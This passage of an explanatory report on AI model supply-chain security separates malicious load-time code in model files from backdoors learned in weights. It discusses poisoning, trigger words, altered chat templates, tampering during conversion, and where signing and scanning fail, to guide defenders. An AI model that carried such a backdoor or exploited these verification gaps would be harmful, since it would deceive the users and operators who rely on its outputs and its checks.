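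The definitions also matter more now because OWASP used incident data in the ranking for the first time. According to Invicti, OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The incident data counted for a quarter of the ranking and a community vote for the rest. Classifying an incident meant choosing an entry for it, and under the 2025 wording a malicious pickle file could have gone into either of the two neighbouring entries. Enough of these choices could change which entry looked more common.

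The source of the data may also have an effect. Vulnerability databases mainly record software flaws, so they are unlikely to list a learned backdoor in an uploaded model. Any incidents they contributed to the poisoning entry may not have involved a trigger hidden in the weights.

Invicti also reports that OWASP replaced the references under each entry with one appendix that maps the list to nine outside frameworks. The nine include ATLAS and two NIST documents on managing AI risk, but not the NIST taxonomy of attacks. An organization that uses the agencies' guidance therefore still has no direct way to match its NIST codes for poisoning to OWASP's entries.

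### "Poisoning" and "backdoor" in other writing

Researchers use these words more freely than official guidance does. *Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses "malicious code poisoning attacks" to mean code that runs when someone loads a model or a dataset. The researchers' system monitored more than 705,000 models and 176,000 datasets on Hugging Face for more than three months and found 91 malicious models and nine malicious dataset-loading scripts. Some opened a reverse shell, and others stole browser passwords or collected information about the computer.

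None of these findings concerns behaviour a model learned. The researchers also list "backdoor installation" as one goal of such attacks, presumably meaning hidden access to a computer, since their subject is code. A search for research on poisoning and backdoors in pre-trained models could easily return this paper next to *BadNets*, though the two studies share almost no methods.

The nine scripts extend the ambiguity from models to datasets. At the time of the study, Hugging Face's library ran a dataset's loading script by default when a user loaded the dataset. An attacker could therefore "poison" a dataset by putting harmful code in its loading script, while leaving every example accurate. Souly and colleagues instead poisoned the text itself, without any script. Checking a dataset's files for harmful code would help against the first attack but not the second.

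Judgements about file formats can mislead in the same way. Zhao and colleagues correctly label safetensors "Secure" in a comparison of how well formats resist code injection. Without that context, readers could take the label to mean that a model in this format is safe to use, when its weights could still contain a backdoor.

*Models Are Codes* avoids most of the confusion by including the word "code" in "code poisoning". Shortened forms, such as "poisoned models" from Siddiq and colleagues, cause confusion. ThreatRoundup used "Poisoned AI Models" in its headline about the November 2026 campaigns, which relied on altered templates and a hidden Windows program. Neither phrase describes poisoning in the strict sense, because the attacks did not depend on a change to the weights.

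The loose use of "backdoor" is easier to defend. In computer security, the word has long meant a hidden way into a system, and JFrog used it this way for a model that opened a reverse shell. Machine-learning researchers borrowed the word for a model's hidden response to a trigger. Both uses are correct in their own field, but a person reading about model hubs is likely to come across both. "Trojan" is ambiguous in the same way. IARPA's TrojAI programme studied behaviours in a model's weights, while the trojan in the Mir2k files was an ordinary Windows program.

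### How common the merging is

The table shows whether each document names the two risks separately, whether its definitions distinguish them, and whether it recommends different checks for each.

| Document | Separate names | Separate definitions | Separate checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, February 2026 announcement | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Vassilev and colleagues, NIST taxonomy | Only poisoning has an entry | Poisoning defined, code attacks mostly out of scope | Yes |
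| MITRE, *ATLAS* | Yes | Yes, though some tactics fit both | None in the tactics |
| NCSC New Zealand and partners | Yes | Yes, after a blurred opening | Mostly |
| OWASP, LLM03:2025 | In some scenarios | No | Partly |
| OWASP, LLM04:2025 | Yes | Only data poisoning defined | Only for poisoning |
| OWASP's 2026 list, as described by HackerDNA | Yes | Mostly | Partly |
| Zhao and colleagues | No, "poisoning" means code | Only code attacks defined | Only for code |

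None of these documents defines a single risk that explicitly includes both malicious pickle files and backdoored weights. LLM04 in OWASP's 2025 list comes closest, because it puts both under one title and leaves half of that title undefined. OWASP seems to have corrected much of this in 2026.

Smaller slips are common, even among organizations that understand the difference. The eight agencies blurred the two risks in one sentence and OWASP did so in two scenarios, while Microsoft's catalogue uses "backdoor" in a sense that its own researchers carefully qualified. Eight documents are too few to give a meaningful percentage, and they include some of the most carefully written work on the subject. Headlines and product pages are probably worse, since their writers have less room for definitions and more reason to choose a frightening word.

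## Whether one category or two leads to better protection

Confusing malicious code with learned backdoors does harm only if it changes which precautions people take. There are good arguments both for treating them as a single risk, "malicious models", and for keeping them separate.

### The case for one category

Both harms arrive in the same download, and the user makes a single decision about whether to trust the publisher. A publisher who would set the weight on "cf" to −6 might also add a call that steals passwords. A user who chooses a more reputable publisher lowers both risks without understanding either.

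Checks on a file's origin also work when the defender doesn't know what kind of attack to expect. If someone adds an opcode or changes a weight in the honest spam filter after its release, the file's hash changes. When Google (2025) released a tool for signing models, it grouped altered weights, architectural backdoors and code in saved files together as supply-chain risks. For most of them, it recommended signing the model during training and verifying the signature before every use.

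An attacker can also combine methods. Sleepy Pickle used code to change weights, and the Mir2k files paired a Windows trojan with an altered chat template. A company that makes one team responsible for code and another for model behaviour might close the case after dealing with only half of such an attack.

Developers may also follow one simple rule at most. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, searched GitHub for the names of 16,977 Hugging Face models that Protect AI's database listed as unsafe. They found 3,757 of the models (22.1%) in at least one project. They also looked for recurring patterns in 1,156 Python files that used listed models, and none of the patterns included a hash check or any other test of where the model came from. In one file, the developer loaded a listed model with PyTorch's restricted loader switched off.

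Many of the listed models are probably harmless, because file scanners often raise false alarms. The one that appeared most often is a tiny model that Hugging Face made for its own tests. But a project that checks nothing would be just as exposed to a malicious model.

### The case for two

The two risks differ in ways that matter as soon as the user wants to do more than pick a publisher.

| | Malicious code | Learned backdoor |
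|---|---|---|
| What can detect it | A file scanner, or a record of system calls | A backdoor scanner, or a test that includes the trigger |
| What removes it | Copying the weights into a clean file | Replacing the weights, and sometimes further training |
| Known cases on hubs | Hundreds, many of them tests by researchers | No confirmed attack as of early December 2026 |
| Who suffers first | Whoever loads the model | Whoever relies on its output, often a customer |

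A company that treats both risks as "malicious models" could easily spend money on the wrong defence. It might buy a second file scanner to protect customers from manipulated answers, or pay for behavioural tests while its staff load pickle files on computers that store passwords. The two risks also require different expertise. Security staff can isolate a computer without knowing what a model is for, but judging whether the model's answers are suspicious requires knowledge of its task.

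Relying on a trusted publisher also protects less against backdoors than against malicious code, because an honest publisher is more likely to unknowingly pass on a backdoor than a password stealer.

Nguyen and colleagues' results show how a word with two meanings can mislead readers. Of the 289 listed models in the code they studied, 237 had warnings about code that runs during loading, 59 had warnings about unsafe operations at inference, and none had a warning about a backdoor. In Protect AI's database, "backdoor" means a hidden change to the architecture, so the absence of backdoor warnings is no evidence about the weights. A reader who knew only the machine-learning sense of the word would still find it reassuring.

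### Ten controls compared

Going through the usual precautions one at a time is a fairer test of the two arguments.

| Control | Effect on malicious code | Effect on a learned backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Safe formats | Leave no place for a function call in the weights file | None, because they preserve the weights |
| File scanning | Finds known or suspicious instructions | None, unless someone has already reported the same file |
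| Isolated loading | Limits what the code can reach | Limits an agent's commands if the isolation continues during use, but not wrong answers |
| Hashes and signatures | Reveal changes made after signing | Reveal changes made after signing |
| Supplier vetting | Makes a dishonest or careless publisher less likely | The same, though an honest publisher may have used poisoned data |
| AI bills of materials | Help trace affected products once someone finds the code | Help trace models descended from a backdoored one |
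| Performance testing | Almost none, because the code runs before the test | Catches a backdoor that damages ordinary accuracy or whose trigger is in the test |
| Backdoor scanning | None | Searches the weights or outputs for signs of a trigger |
| Output monitoring | Little, because the code can act without changing any output | Can reveal the behaviour once an attacker uses the trigger |
| Retraining | None, because loading the model has already run the code | Weakens some backdoors |

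Only three of the ten defences work in much the same way against both risks: hashes and signatures, supplier vetting, and bills of materials. All three concern the model's origin. The other seven help mainly against one risk or the other. A single category is therefore enough for deciding whose models to consider, but choosing how to check a particular model requires two.

Several of these controls work only if people use them carefully. Isolated loading protects a company only while the model stays isolated. If an employee tests a pickle file on a spare computer and then loads it on a server, the file's code runs again there. It is safer to extract the weights on the spare computer without running that code, and move only the weights to the server.

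Safe formats and restricted loaders also depend on settings that developers can change. Nguyen and colleagues found 553 places where a program loaded a listed model in a way that the reported threat could exploit. They included 261 of these because the developer had left out or disabled a safeguard. This count somewhat overstates the danger, since recent versions of PyTorch restrict loading by default. Developers are harder to excuse in the 48 cases where they explicitly turned on `trust_remote_code`.

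Retraining is the least predictable of the ten. In the experiments by Zhan and colleagues, it greatly weakened simple backdoors but had much less effect on one built to withstand it. If a user retrains a model and then fails to trigger a backdoor, that is only weak evidence that the model has none, because the user doesn't know the trigger.

### How signing works

A digital signature lets a user check who released a model and whether anyone has changed it since. The OpenSSF Model Signing format, which Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe, covers a whole folder of files at once. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry coalition that includes Google and Nvidia, recommends the format. The process works like this:

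1. The publisher's computer calculates a hash of every file in the folder.
2. It writes the file names and hashes into a list called a manifest.
3. The publisher signs the manifest with a private key, a secret number. Anyone can check the result with a matching public key.
4. The publisher releases the signed manifest as a separate file beside the model.
5. The user checks that the signature is valid and belongs to the publisher the user expected.
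6. The user's computer calculates the hashes of the downloaded files and compares them with the manifest.

Private keys are inconvenient to store, and losing one is a serious problem. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes an alternative: the publisher logs in and receives a certificate that is valid just long enough to sign one model. The signature also goes into a public log, so a company can notice if a rogue employee signs a model in its name.

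Users are most likely to skip the fifth step. A valid signature from a stranger proves only that the stranger signed the file. IBM therefore tells users of its Granite models to give the verification program the exact address of the expected signer.

Suppose an honest publisher signs the spam filter whose numbers are 2, 1.5, 0 and −1. If an attacker who controls a mirror site changes the 0 to −6, or adds code that steals passwords, the hash no longer matches and the sixth step fails. But every step succeeds if the attacker signs the −6 version and publishes it under another name. Every step also succeeds if the honest publisher trained on emails that an attacker had poisoned, because the −6 was already in the file when the publisher calculated the first hash.

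A signature cannot show that training was clean, because it only links a name to a set of bytes. Google's guarantee that users can trust a signed model holds only if nobody has compromised the training infrastructure. In an earlier post, Google (2023) listed a compromised training process among the attacks that model signing does not cover.

CoSAI suggests that publishers also sign statements about how they made a model or how it scored on a test. These statements help an honest publisher supply more evidence, but the signature proves only who made them. If a statement turns out to be false, users can stop trusting that publisher's later models, but this doesn't protect those who have already used the current one.

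A signature also protects only the files it covers. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that uses templates and other files that publishers often leave out when they sign the weights. Signing the whole folder and verifying the signature when the model runs would prevent the attack.

Converted models create a further gap. Someone other than the publisher often makes the GGUF version of a language model. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) points out that this person could add a backdoor during conversion and then validly sign the result. A user could catch the change by repeating the conversion and comparing hashes, but none of the 198 repositories that Liu and Tsai checked, all among the most downloaded for GGUF, recorded enough about the software setup to allow this check.

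Better records of conversion settings would solve much of the problem. For four repositories, Liu and Tsai worked out two missing settings and then reproduced seven of eight files exactly. But an exact match rules out only tampering during conversion. If the full-precision weights already contain a backdoor, a file converted from them without tampering will still match.

Some publishers now sign their models routinely. According to CoSAI, Nvidia has signed every model it has published in its own catalogue since March 2025. But *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that the companies running models still have to set up signature checks on downloads by hand.

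### Bills of materials

An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a model's components and origins. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published the minimum contents it should have. These include hashes, the model's lineage and the source of its training data, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026). SecurityWeek notes that they are not mandatory.

Such a list helps a company respond to an attack that someone else has detected, though it doesn't detect attacks itself. If researchers found a backdoor in a popular base model, a company with complete lists could quickly find every product built on that model. Lineage matters more for backdoors than for malicious code, because a backdoor may pass to every model fine-tuned from the original.

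Today's AI bills of materials, which list what went into a model, are too incomplete to reveal poisoned training data. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, generated one for each of 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads. The average completeness score was 54 out of 100. Basic fields such as the model's name were always present, but only 38,542 lists (39%) named any dataset. The score measures whether fields are filled in and does not check whether the entries are true. Even a true entry for a large collection of web pages would not reveal 250 poisoned documents inside it.

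### Which risk each recommendation addresses

NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, guidance that agencies from eight countries issued jointly, recommends most of the ten controls. Together, the two relevant entries in OWASP's 2025 list, "Supply Chain" and "Data and Model Poisoning", also recommend most of them. The table shows which risk, if any, these documents connect with each control.

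| Control | Eight agencies | OWASP's two entries |
|---|---|---|
| Safe formats | Serialization attacks | No recommendation |
| File scanning | Malicious content and hidden malware | No recommendation for model files |
| Isolated loading | Recommended for outside data, not for models | Sandboxing, but only to keep unverified data away from the model |
| Hashes and signatures | Integrity in general | Weak provenance in general |
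| Supplier vetting | Poisoned or modified models | Supply-chain risks in general |
| AI bills of materials | Choice of model in general | Tampering with packages, licensing and data origins |
| Performance testing | Poisoning, or gradual decline in performance | Choice of model in general, and signs of poisoning |
| Backdoor scanning | Not mentioned by name | Not mentioned by name, though anomaly detection is recommended for tampering and poisoning |
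| Output monitoring | Misuse and backdoor poisoning | Signs of poisoning |
| Retraining | Some poisoning, and hidden malware | Fine-tuning for accuracy, not as a defence |

The agencies usually name the risk that a protection addresses, and they mostly match the two correctly. A reader worried about serialization attacks will find safe formats, and one worried about triggers will find testing and monitoring. The agencies added performance testing only in March 2026, according to the list of changes in the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026). They warn that comparing performance is worthless if someone has also poisoned the reference data. Their section on data adds that hashes and signatures do not cover changes made before publication. That warning applies equally to models, but the section on models only cross-references it.

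OWASP's recommendations have a larger gap. OWASP warns about malicious pickle files in its poisoning entry, but neither entry recommends choosing a code-free format, scanning model files for instructions or loading them in isolation. OWASP does mention a scanner for Hugging Face's conversion bot, but as an aid to monitoring shared development environments. Several of the other measures, such as watching the training loss, help only people who train a model, not those who download one.

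The gap is what one would expect when writers cover two risks in one entry but have only one in mind. But it is a single example, and OWASP may have left these measures out for another reason. The 2026 edition does discuss safer formats, according to HackerDNA's guide.

### A model from an unknown account

Suppose a company finds a fine-tuned version of a well-known language model on Hugging Face. The weights are in safetensors format, the uploader's account is new and unfamiliar, and the model has passed every scan on the site.

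The format shows that the weights file contains no code to run. The hub's scans found nothing malicious in the files they could examine. If the company's own library supplies the architecture and `trust_remote_code` is off, the risk from load-time code is low.

Nobody has shown that the weights are free of a backdoor, or that the model descends from the one named on its page. The chat template may also be unsafe, since the altered templates that Fogel and colleagues uploaded passed the same scans. A signature would confirm only that the unknown account had signed the files. Siddiq and colleagues point out that even a verified badge from Hugging Face would confirm an organization's identity, not that a security audit had taken place.

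Whether to pay for another check depends on what the model will do. Roughly, a check is worth running if it costs less than

P(backdoor) × P(the check finds it) × loss if the backdoor goes unnoticed

Nobody knows how likely such a model is to have a backdoor, so these numbers are only an illustration. Suppose one in 10,000 has a backdoor and a backdoor scanner would find half of them. If a backdoored spam filter would cost the company $10,000, scanning the filter is worth 1/10,000 × 1/2 × $10,000 = $0.50. If a backdoored coding agent with access to the company's servers would cost $5 million, scanning the agent is worth $250. A scan that cost $50 in computing and staff time would make sense for the agent but not for the filter.

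For the spam filter, the company should test the model on a few thousand of its own emails, which it would want to do anyway to measure accuracy. The test would probably miss a rare trigger, so the company should also keep the spam that employees report. A spammer profits from a backdoor only by sending many emails that contain the trigger. If 40 of the last 50 reported emails included "cf", a word count would expose the trigger. A trigger based on length or topic would be harder to spot. Training a filter from a trusted base model may take less work than these checks, and then the company wouldn't need the stranger's weights.

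The company should first restrict what the coding agent can do. It can run the agent in a sandbox with no stored passwords, block network connections that the work doesn't require, and have a person approve risky commands. These limits reduce the damage from any backdoor, whatever its trigger, and from an altered template or a malicious web page that misleads a model that has no backdoor. The company can also compare the template with the original publisher's, which takes a few minutes. A backdoor scan is a sensible next step. A warning would be a good reason to reject the model, but a clean result is not a reason to loosen the limits, because the scanner looks for only some kinds of trigger.

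The company should also ask whether it needs this version of the model. If the original publisher's release does nearly as well on the company's own programming tasks, using that release instead avoids the risk from the unknown account.

### Evidence on how users read a clean scan

The main argument against merging the two risks is that users will take a clean file scan as proof that the weights are safe. The closest evidence is a survey by Digregorio and colleagues of 53 people who had loaded or shared models. In it, 39 of them (74%) said they would feel more comfortable loading a shared model from a hub with security scanners.

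The survey also showed participants two nearly identical pieces of code for loading a Keras model, one with `safe_mode` off and one with it on. Turning it on raised their average comfort from 4.5 to 7.8 out of 10. The number worried about arbitrary code fell from 44 to eight, although the researchers had found ways around the setting. The group was small, and the researchers recruited it through social media and professional contacts.

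The survey did not ask participants what they thought the scanners had checked. Feeling more comfortable after a malware scan is reasonable, since the scan lowers the risk of malware. To show that users wrongly take a clean malware scan as evidence against a backdoor, researchers would have to ask them how likely they think malicious code and a learned backdoor each are, show them a clean scan, and ask again. If the estimate for the backdoor fell about as much as the estimate for malicious code, users would be reading too much into the scan.

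There appears to be no study of this kind, so it is only an inference that merging the two risks does harm. Dell Enterprise Hub presents malware scans as evidence about a model's behaviour, which makes the inference more plausible, but this shows how a seller describes scans, not how users make decisions. The findings of Nguyen and colleagues make the inference less plausible. If thousands of projects refer to models that a public database lists as unsafe, many developers may never look at scan results and so would not be misled by how they are labelled.

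A reader who relies on OWASP's 2025 advice about poisoning could also make the opposite mistake and neglect malicious files, the more common of the two risks.
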